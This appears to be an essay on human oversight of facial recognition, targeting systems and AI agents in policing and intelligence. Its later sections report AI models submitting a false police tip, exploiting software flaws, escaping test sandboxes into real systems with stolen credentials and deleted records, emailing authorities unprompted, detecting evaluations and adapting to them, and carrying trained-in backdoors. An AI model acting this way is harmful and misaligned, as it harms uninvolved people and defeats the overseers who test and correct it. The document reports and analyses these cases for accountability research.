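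Retrospective facial recognition searches can lead police to someone's door weeks later, without the immediate conversation that follows a street check. British police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% produced at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. A search can return lookalikes whether or not the right person is in the database, so the 74% is not a success rate. It means that about 216,000 searches produced at least one face to check, which shows how much depends on the people who read the results.

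In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary published a report on those checks. In the inspectors' words, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some acted on a possible match without making enough other inquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors thought this created a risk of wrongful arrest, but their published findings don't give the number of people wrongly arrested. That number may be impossible to establish, because forces don't always record their searches.

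In British practice, two people already check a facial recognition match before an arrest. A trained operator compares the pictures, and the investigating officer then reviews the match with the rest of the evidence. One man, Choudhury, learned that his arrest had begun with a face search only after he complained about it. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police told him the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force nevertheless concluded that it wasn't racial profiling, citing the officers' own assessment of the images even though that check hadn't prevented the mistake.

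*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches as probable cause, the level of suspicion American police legally need for an arrest, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate. In one case from the area, software gave a 93% match between a man from Fort Myers, some 300 miles away, and a suspect filmed at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Two witnesses then picked his photograph out of a line-up. Police arrested him in 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

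The 93% measured how alike the pictures were, not the probability that he was guilty. The line-up was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the software had searched for someone who looked like the suspect, and a witness who remembers the suspect will naturally choose that person. His phone records or a colleague in Fort Myers could have shown that the match was wrong. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that 15 American police departments had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

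### An alert that someone had already cancelled

On 20 October 2025, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting outside with friends after football practice. He had been eating crisps, and a gun detection system made by Omnilert flagged the packet in the school's camera footage as a possible firearm. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

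Human reviewers at Omnilert saw the picture first and passed it on as a possible gun. The school district's security staff then saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert, as the safeguard requires. This made no difference, because the principal didn't realise they had cancelled it and told the school's police officer, who called for help.

Omnilert said the system had worked as intended, because its purpose was to get a picture to people quickly for them to verify. That is a fair description of the software, but the student's safety also depended on how people handled the alert. A school could prevent this failure by alerting the police only after someone confirms the threat, and by sending any cancellation to everyone who saw the alert. Waiting for confirmation would delay the response to a real gun, which matters, but a few seconds' delay seems acceptable, given that Omnilert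 says its staff forwarded the picture to the district within seconds.

### A minute to decide

The Patriot batteries that shot down two allied jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq used software that classified incoming objects and recommended which to shoot down. On 23 March, the system at a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified an approaching object as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board.

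The crew was in the loop but had almost nothing to check the machine's classification against. A British inquiry found that the criteria for classifying missiles were too broad, so a descending aircraft could fit them. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, probably wasn't working. The battery also lacked the full communications that would have given the crew a wider view of the airspace. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system showed a missile that didn't exist. Because the system was set to fire automatically, it launched when an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready.

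A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software". Such training makes sense against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to deliberate. But in this war Iraq was firing few missiles and many allied aircraft were flying, so a crew had much more reason than usual to doubt an alarm.

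### Overruling a machine that is right

People also reject correct information. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, reported that it was descending towards them. A machine that fired only at descending targets might have saved the passengers. Arkin has this kind of case in mind when he says that fear clouds soldiers' judgement.

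In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could override a risk score when deciding whom to release before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better, presumably because they made good use of information about the case that the score left out.

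People are more likely to miss a real threat when threats are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search simulated X-rays of luggage, and they missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The reviewers of the 50,000 alerts would also rarely see a real threat, since only about one alert in 100 would be correct. A reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time and would let every plotter go. At a London camera, where more than 99% of alerts are correct, an officer who accepted every alert would also nearly always be right. In both jobs, reviewers learn from experience to stop checking. OpenAI's decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker may be an example of habitually dismissing alerts, if its staff were used to seeing alarming chats that led to nothing.

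### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green drew on such evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world that let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person supervises them. He wrote that all of them rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do this (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). If people can't, the policy leaves the errors in place and makes the algorithm look safe enough to buy. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the clerk or officer who approved the output. The policy would then be worse than no rule, because without one the agency would at least have to defend the algorithm itself.

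Choudhury's case fits this argument well. Green wants an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the task, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether the agency may use the algorithm. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

The best counter-evidence comes from a child welfare office. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A computer fault had caused the office's software to display some wrong risk scores. The workers didn't know this, but they were more likely to override a score when it was wrong. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they had much more information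 of their own to check the score against than most people in the laboratory experiments did.

Gaube and colleagues accept most of the criticism but reply that its focus is too narrow. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they distinguish three increasingly ambitious roles for a person: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and working with it to do better than either could alone. Vaccaro's averages show that the third is hard but don't rule out the first two. Gaube and colleagues also argue for several layers of review. An officer looking at one match can't see that the software wrongly matches Black women more often than white men, but an analyst looking at a year of results can see this and get the threshold changed.

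I think Green is right about who should bear the burden of proof. Oversight sometimes works, as it did in Allegheny County, so abandoning it would be a mistake. But nobody can tell from a policy's wording whether oversight will work in a particular police station, and few forces have checked.

### What makes reviewers better

More time helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, within limits. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people who had longer to decide were less likely to stick with an AI's wrong answer, and suggested giving people more time on the cases where the AI is least sure. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective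 and frustrating, and preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on the kinds of answer where they thought the AI was weak. The workshops recorded how the work felt but didn't measure how many errors each approach caught, so the approach they preferred still needs testing.

The reviewer also needs evidence that the machine hasn't used, as the call workers had and the Patriot crew didn't. For a face match, that could be a record of the suspect's bank card being used in another town at the time of the crime. A second person looking at the same screen is a poor substitute. Skitka and colleagues (2000) repeated the cockpit experiment with crews of two and found that they ignored problems and followed bad advice as often as people working alone. The EU's two-person check on biometric matches could have the same weakness. Having the two people work separately should help, but they may still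 be looking at the same two photographs.

Reviewers can also judge a case themselves before they see the machine's result. P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) had forensic examiners rate pairs of faces without seeing the best algorithms' ratings, then combined the ratings. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) tested whether the order of a computer's candidate list affects fingerprint examiners by secretly moving the true match up or down the list. Examiners were more likely to declare a false match near the top of a list and to miss a true one further down. Police could remove this effect at almost no cost by shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores.

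But committing to an answer first makes people less willing to change it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Asking reviewers to answer first is therefore better suited to decisions where a false alert does more harm than a missed one, such as an arrest, than to a first look at possible bomb threats.

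To help screeners catch rare threats, airport software inserts pictures of guns and bombs into the X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Wolfe's team found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback made people less likely to miss rare ones later. A police force could mix lookalikes, known to be the wrong person, into the face matches its officers review. It would then learn each reviewer's error rate, which Green's test requires and almost no force can now supply. The test cases have to resemble real mistakes. They must also never reach anyone who might act on them, because police could then stop an innocent person, as they did at Kenwood High School.

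None of this helps if a reviewer can't overrule the machine. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to use it, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. The security staff in Baltimore County had the knowledge, but saying no didn't stop the police. Police in Spain use a program called VioGén to score the risk that a man will attack his partner again. Officers may raise the score, but a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. That could mean the program is usually right or that officers find it safer to agree.

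There is less evidence that freedom to refuse improves decisions than there is for the other measures, because researchers can't easily recreate pressure from a superior officer in a laboratory. The closest experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), tested accountability instead. Participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. A force that asks officers to explain every rejected alert but never an accepted one gives them an incentive to accept alerts rather than judge them accurately.

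## Whether secret security systems can be audited

Outsiders can find out whether reviewers catch mistakes only if they can see the records. Police and intelligence agencies often refuse access because criminals or enemies who knew how a system worked could avoid detection. This is sometimes a good reason to keep a system's rules secret, since a terrorist who knew which purchases triggered an alert could avoid making them. It is a poor reason to hide error rates, because a bank robber gains almost nothing from learning how often a face search picks the wrong man.

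Police don't always decide consistently what has to stay secret. The researcher Clare Garvie waited more than two years for a lawsuit to produce 3,700 pages on how New York's police edit photos before a face search. FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech* quotes her as saying that the department first called all the records exempt and then claimed to have none. The police also gave her centre a heavily redacted user guide to the software, while lawyers in another case received the same guide in full, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy researcher ordered to return 20 accidentally shared pages*. Pinto (2026) reports in *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records Might Land Commissioner Tisch* that the city's police commissioner may now be held in contempt of court in a dispute over 125,000 other surveillance records.

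An audit is a compromise in which a few trusted outsiders see what the public can't and then publish their conclusions. They can check a system's accuracy if they have cases where the right answer is known. They need a log of searches and the case files behind them to check whether officers used the system lawfully, and a record of every step to check whether the operator followed the rules it announced. These checks are separate because an officer can use an accurate system unlawfully, for example by tracking his ex-wife with a number plate reader.

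### New York's 26,000 face searches

The New York Police Department (NYPD) publishes its rules for retrospective facial recognition in *Facial Recognition* (2026). The software searches arrest and parole photographs. A trained investigator compares the faces it returns with the original picture, colleagues review the investigator's choice, and a supervisor gives final approval. Searching any other collection of photographs requires permission from three senior officials. The department says in the policy that it has never arrested anyone solely because of a match.

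In November 2026, New York City's inspector general for the police published a review of the NYPD's facial recognition searches. It found that the department largely complies with the city's 2020 law on disclosing surveillance technology but has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Police ran about 26,000 face searches in 2025. In the Intelligence Division, about a third of searches lacked the supervisor's review that policy requires.

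CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) puts the number of unreviewed searches at about 8,700, which is probably wrong. That figure is a third of 26,000, but the article attributes the 26,000 searches to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes them to the Intelligence Division, so the one-third fraction is safer to rely on than the total.

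Investigators also searched with photographs of well-known people in place of suspects, which breaks the force's rules. Garvie had exposed this practice years earlier, when she found that police had used a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson instead of a grainy image of a suspect.

These findings are mostly about whether police followed their own rules, which does not establish whether a search found the right person. Nobody can calculate how many of the 26,000 searches led to the wrong person. According to Amnesty International, records released after a lawsuit show that the force stopped tracking the accuracy of its face searches in 2015 because the error rate was too high. Laboratory tests by NIST measure how well the software performs, but not how accurate these searches were.

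The remaining evidence is the mistakes that defence lawyers discover. Police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 for public lewdness in Manhattan. The suspect was 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in custody before the case was dismissed. His lawyers at the Legal Aid Society (2025) complained to the inspector general about a wrongful arrest that followed a false facial recognition match and a suggestive photo line-up. If the line-up counts as separate evidence, such an arrest is consistent with the claim that nobody is arrested "solely" because of a match. Legal Aid has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, and others have probably gone unnoticed.

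The inspector general's previous attempt had achieved less. NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022) criticized the police for describing several tools in a single policy, which made oversight harder. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* reported that the inspectors couldn't audit face searches because requests came in by different routes and investigators altered the pictures before searching. The Daily Dot reported that the police then rejected 14 of 15 recommendations, including two on how they use and audit facial recognition.

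The city council responded in 2025 with laws that the police couldn't reject. One requires the police to give the inspectors an itemised list of all their surveillance technology and update it twice a year, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight measures passed to monitor NYPD surveillance tech expansion*. The inspectors made 17 new recommendations in a 2026 report, which the police say they are reviewing.

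There are also few inspectors. Their head left in December 2025, and even with every vacancy filled they would have about one investigator for every 2,400 officers, according to Hoodline (2026). A small staff can still find a common failure. If investigators read a random sample of 400 of the 26,000 searches, they could estimate the percentage in which supervisors skipped a review, accurate to within about five percentage points. But if one officer had made 20 improper searches, the sample would have only a 27% chance of including any of those searches.

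### What search logs catch

Reviewing logs has exposed large-scale misuse. Under Section 702, a surveillance law, US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including some exchanged with Americans, and the FBI may search them. In May 2023 the government released an opinion by the court that supervises this programme. It described more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers had found such searches by reviewing the FBI's records.

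The FBI then changed its software so that searches no longer included this data unless officers chose to include it. Searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in one year to about 119,000 the next. That is a good result for an audit, although many of the earlier searches may have been accidental.

Logs have also revealed misuse by individual officers. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock's cameras 228 times to track his former girlfriend and her new partner. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an officer in 2026 after someone looked up a number plate on a website that collects released Flock logs and found that the officer had searched for it repeatedly. Releasing logs lets the people with most reason to suspect misuse check for it, but it can also alert a real suspect to police interest. Delaying release by some months would reduce that risk.

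Like Flock's filters, a log relies on the reason an officer types in, and the chief in Kansas gave reasons such as a missing child. An auditor can detect a false reason only by comparing the log with something independent, such as a case number that leads to a real case. A log also doesn't show what happened after the search, such as whether the officer passed an address to a friend.

Logs also don't record what happens outside the system. A court-appointed monitor found that New York police had failed to report almost 10,000 stops in a year, according to *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026). The force also searched Flock's database 1,710 times without a contract with the company, according to *NYPD Searched Flock Database 1,710 Times Without Contract* (News Facts Network, 2026). In another case, a fire marshal used the face search company Clearview AI to help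 New York police identify a student protester, so the search would not have appeared in the police's own face recognition system.

### Watching the intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies publish no equivalent of New York's policy. To investigate how they use AI, the campaign group Privacy International had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and official speeches. Its *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) concludes that the agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets, almost entirely in secret. It adds that British agencies are exempt from many rules and use AI "with few guardrails or consequences".

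The first conclusion is an inference, as the group's wording makes clear. The second is too strong if it means that nobody can look inside. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has a right to any documents and information the job requires, including access to the agencies' computer systems. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, most warrants for intercepting messages or collecting data in bulk need approval from both a minister and one of the commissioner's judges. The commissioner's staff inspect the agencies afterwards. The commissioner reports every year to the prime minister, who may remove sensitive passages before publication. The commissioner must also tell anyone seriously harmed by an agency's error, if telling them is in the public interest.

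These powers exceed those of New York's inspectors, but they were designed for overseeing the collection of data more than its analysis. The act defines the "examination" of bulk material as people reading, looking at or listening to it. Software that reads a million messages and summarises ten doesn't fit this definition well. A 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a judge has approved a category of such data, an agency can add datasets to it without asking again. Agencies wanted the change partly because they need large datasets to train AI.

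Inspectors with full access can also miss problems. In 2019 MI5, the domestic intelligence service, told the commissioner that it had been storing intercepted data without the required safeguards. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5's handling of the data had been unlawful since 2014. Inspectors had visited throughout that time but learned the full extent of the problem only when MI5 told them.

The American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has shown that outsiders can judge whether a secret programme works and publish their findings without helping terrorists. In 2014 it reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Its members, who had access to classified files, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection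 the following year.

Auditors are a weak check on a government that can dismiss them at will. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, who couldn't issue reports on the board's behalf. A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. In Britain, the prime minister normally needs a vote in both houses of Parliament to dismiss the commissioner.

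### Proving that a secret rule was followed

One of the removed board members, the computer scientist Edward Felten, had helped develop a way of checking secret decisions that depends less on trusting an auditor. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Felten and colleagues observe that publishing a program's code doesn't prove that an agency used that code. They propose having the agency commit to its rule in advance and then prove that it applied the same rule to everyone, which they call procedural regularity.

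A commitment is like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read the contents, and the agency can't change them later. Arithmetic can provide the same guarantees. Suppose an airport searches the bags of passengers whose secret score is at least 6. It gives 3 points for each ticket a person bought with cash in the past year and 2 points for each ticket bought by card on the day of travel. Alice bought one ticket with cash and two by card on the day, so her score is 7. She wants to know that the airport didn't invent special points for her.

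1. Before screening anyone, the airport commits to each points value. It picks a random number, calculates 2^points × 3^random, divides by 23 and keeps only the remainder. With 3 points and the random number 4, that is 8 × 81 = 648, which leaves 4. With 2 points and the random number 5, it is 4 × 243 = 972, which leaves 6. The airport publishes the 4 and the 6.
2. Alice multiplies these commitments together, using each one once for every ticket of that kind. She gets 4 × 6 × 6 = 144, which leaves 6.
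3. The airport tells her the score, 7, and the sum of the matching random numbers, 4 + 5 + 5 = 14.
4. Alice calculates 2^7 × 3^14, divides by 23 and again gets a remainder of 6. The two results match, so her score came from the values the airport had committed to.

With numbers this small, the airport could cheat by finding a false score and random number that also leave 6. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes this practically impossible.

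The method still reveals too much, because Alice and another passenger could compare their tickets and scores and work out the secret values. The airport can solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets it convince Alice that her score was at least 6 without revealing the score. Roughly, the airport first commits to some extra random numbers. It then receives an unpredictable challenge and must answer by combining those numbers with its secrets. If the claim is false, the airport has almost no chance of answering correctly, and the random numbers stop Alice from working out the secrets from the answer.

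### Sealed orders and shared phone numbers

The same tools can make it possible to count secret court orders. American judges approve many surveillance orders under seal so that the target doesn't find out, and some stay sealed for years. Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues designed a system for these orders in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). A judge who approves an order publishes a commitment to it. The police and the phone company publish commitments to what they requested and handed over, and prove in zero knowledge that these match the order. A company that handed over data without an order could not produce this proof.

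The courts can also publish totals without revealing any one judge's figures. Each judge splits a number into random-looking parts and sends them to different courts, and only the sum of all the parts is informative. The researchers built a prototype and found it fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

Cryptography can also limit what police see. In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men who robbed rural banks in the American Southwest. It obtained records of the phones near several of the banks, more than 150,000 numbers in all, and looked for a phone that had been near more than one robbery. This worked, but the FBI also learned where many innocent people had been.

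Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum showed in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014) how to find the phone numbers common to several lists without seeing the rest. Several independent bodies each add their own encryption to every number on every list. The order of encryption doesn't matter, so the same phone number always becomes the same scrambled entry. Computers pick out the entries that appear on all the lists, and the bodies jointly decrypt only those. Before decrypting them, the bodies can count the matches and stop if there are too many. The method would still expose a delivery driver who had passed every bank, but it would keep the numbers of over 100,000 other people hidden.

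Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues put such methods into a broader framework in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Their aim is to let people learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. This requires five guarantees:

- the people doing the calculation can't see the raw data
- the answer doesn't give away individual records
- the data come from the right source
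- the calculation is the one everyone agreed to
- no one party can change the rules alone

In New York, for example, inspectors could learn how often supervisors rejected matches for each racial group without receiving any photographs. Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner describe early uses in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). OpenMined, a non-profit that Trask leads, has let outside researchers study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion in this way. Both companies volunteered, which a police unit that works in secret is unlikely to do.

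None of these methods can prove that a rule is just. If the airport's secret rule gave points for being Muslim, the proof would show only that the airport applied the rule consistently. Kroll and his colleagues suggest that an agency could also prove that its rule has some property, such as ignoring religion, but somebody has to decide which properties matter.

Cryptographic proofs also can't show that the data are true. The US target database still listed the school in Minab as a military building. A proof could have shown that officers applied the correct rule to that entry, but it would not have prevented the children's deaths. A digital signature can show who supplied a record and that nobody altered it later, but not that the record was originally accurate.

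A cryptographic proof also covers only the system that produces it. The police could run an audited face search system and ask a fire marshal to run the searches they want to hide from auditors. Finding a second system takes older methods, such as inspecting budgets, questioning staff and protecting whistleblowers. Cryptography would help most where an agency wants to be trusted but can't publish its records, and least where the agency intends to deceive.

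### AI as the auditor

AI could read all of the records, whereas human auditors can read only a small sample. Researchers have already used it to study police body-camera footage, most of which goes unwatched. In *Language from Police Body Camera Footage Shows Racial Disparities in Officer Respect* (2017), Rob Voigt and colleagues analysed 981 traffic stops by police in Oakland, California. People rated a few hundred of the officers' remarks for respect, and a model trained on those ratings scored more than 36,000. The researchers found a pattern that no single recording could have shown. Officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even after accounting for the officer's race, the offence and the outcome of the stop.

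A 2024 study by Nicholas Camp and colleagues used similar methods to test a training course for the same police force. It compared stops before and after the course and found that trained officers more often gave the reason for the stop and reassured the driver. Officers weren't assigned to the course at random, so something else may have contributed to the change. Both studies measured how officers talked. Auditing whether stops were lawful would require a model that can judge lawfulness, which is harder.

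A language model could compare the reason given for every face search with the case file. Suppose 1% of New York's 26,000 searches were improper, and the model flagged 90% of those along with 5% of the proper ones. It would flag 234 improper searches and about 1,290 proper ones, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about 15 improper searches. Only 15% of the flags would be right, but a false flag would do little more than take up an inspector's time. Inspectors should still read some unflagged searches at random to see what the model misses.

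The model might also find missing records. For example, it could search body camera footage for stops and check whether each one has a matching report, which might have revealed many of New York's unreported stops sooner. But an officer who knows how the model works could turn off the camera or copy the wording of reports that pass its checks. The auditor should also use a different model from the one it is checking, because two copies of the same model may misread an intelligence report in the same way.

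Armed forces have released no comparable results for their targeting records. The Pentagon could test the idea on its own archive without publishing any of it. For a set of past strikes, including some that investigators later judged to be mistakes, it could give a model only the information that was available before each strike. Outsiders with security clearance could then publish how many of the mistakes the model flagged and how many sound strikes it wrongly flagged.

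## Whether the AI itself can be relied on

A face-matching program can do little wrong except flag the wrong person or miss the right one. A general-purpose AI agent can fail in many more ways. If a detective gives an agent a burglary case and a login, it might search number plate records, read a suspect's messages, write a summary and email another force. It could do any of these badly, and it could also do something nobody asked for. A precision figure wouldn't reveal such failures, because it measures only the share of alerts that were correct.

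### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect information about open cases. The model filled in and submitted the site's form as someone who might know about one of the murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

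Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They said their safeguards had limited the damage but didn't excuse an AI system for presenting invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide.

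Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from the same review. For example, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

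The Philadelphia tip may have a simpler explanation than an attempt to mislead detectives. The page is for sending tips, so a model told to invent a task there might well send one. The effect on an investigation would be the same either way. When a chatbot company refers a user to the police, its staff read the messages first, but nobody read this tip before the model sent it. An agent working inside a police force could do more damage with the same sentence, because colleagues would find it in an official file rather than a spam folder.

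### Reports that nobody asked for

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which researchers gave the model a fictional job, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, tools such as email, and an instruction to take initiative or act boldly. The model often locked users out of their systems or emailed law enforcement and journalists. In one test it wrote to the US drug regulator about falsified safety data from a clinical trial. The programmer Theo Browne then built a test called SnitchBench, in which models from other companies also contacted the authorities.

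Anthropic replied that ordinary users wouldn't see this behaviour, because it took unusual instructions and tools to produce it. It thought such reports might be right in principle but could go wrong if the model had seen incomplete or misleading evidence. In January 2026 it published a constitution setting out how Claude should behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option", because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough.

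Not reporting suspected crimes to outsiders is a sensible default for a model with many users. If a model handled 100 million conversations a day and wrongly reported one in a million, it would send 100 false reports daily. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, ran a similar warning that false positives from such models would endanger people. The default has a disadvantage in government, where a law-following agent is supposed to be a check on illegal orders. An agency could let its AI agents report suspected crimes to one named outsider, such as an inspector general, who would examine the evidence before anyone acted on it.

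### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of the isolated environment where the company was testing its hacking skills. It broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems, and later found a fourth. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

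The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its work about two months later, with tighter limits on internet access and monitoring during each run.

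Anthropic first described its own cases as mainly operational failures. Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models' written reasoning kept calling the outside world a simulation, and the company took this at face value. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and identified two faults in the models, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness.

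The evidence for biased reasoning comes mostly from Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Researchers restarted the run from various points and edited what the model saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made it mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real, so the model had apparently been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

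Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. It then downloaded user data and deleted records. When researchers reran parts of the episode, it was much less likely to proceed if there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no sign that any of these models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. That is reassuring about motive, but less so for police and armies, who already commonly make mistakes because they want too badly to finish the job. An agent told to find evidence against a suspect might confuse two people with the same name, or search a database without the required warrant because the login worked. In target selection, an agent that habitually explains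 away awkward evidence could identify a school as a barracks because the building used to be one.

An instruction such as "search only this case" is therefore weak protection. Police could instead give the agent a login that opens only that case and require a person to approve any action that can't be reversed.

### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. Developers can add that test now, but they can't anticipate every situation.

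Newer models also often identify situations as possible tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI reports the same tendency in its own models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may give the answers its evaluators expect.

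Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 test runs. If those runs represent its normal work, its developers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if it suspected a test in 96% of them, only 40 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 perfect runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 7%. That figure may be too high, because a model that suspects a test may behave just as it would otherwise, or too low, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

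A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be dangerous outside the laboratory. Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulated ones, so a military agent might treat a real strike as an exercise. Conversely, the language models that used nuclear weapons in invented crises may have done so because nobody would die, so their choices may not show what they would do in a real crisis.

### Hidden behaviour from training

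A model can also carry behaviour that ordinary tests never trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor, and it would make a secret loyalty to a general or a company's chief executive technically possible.

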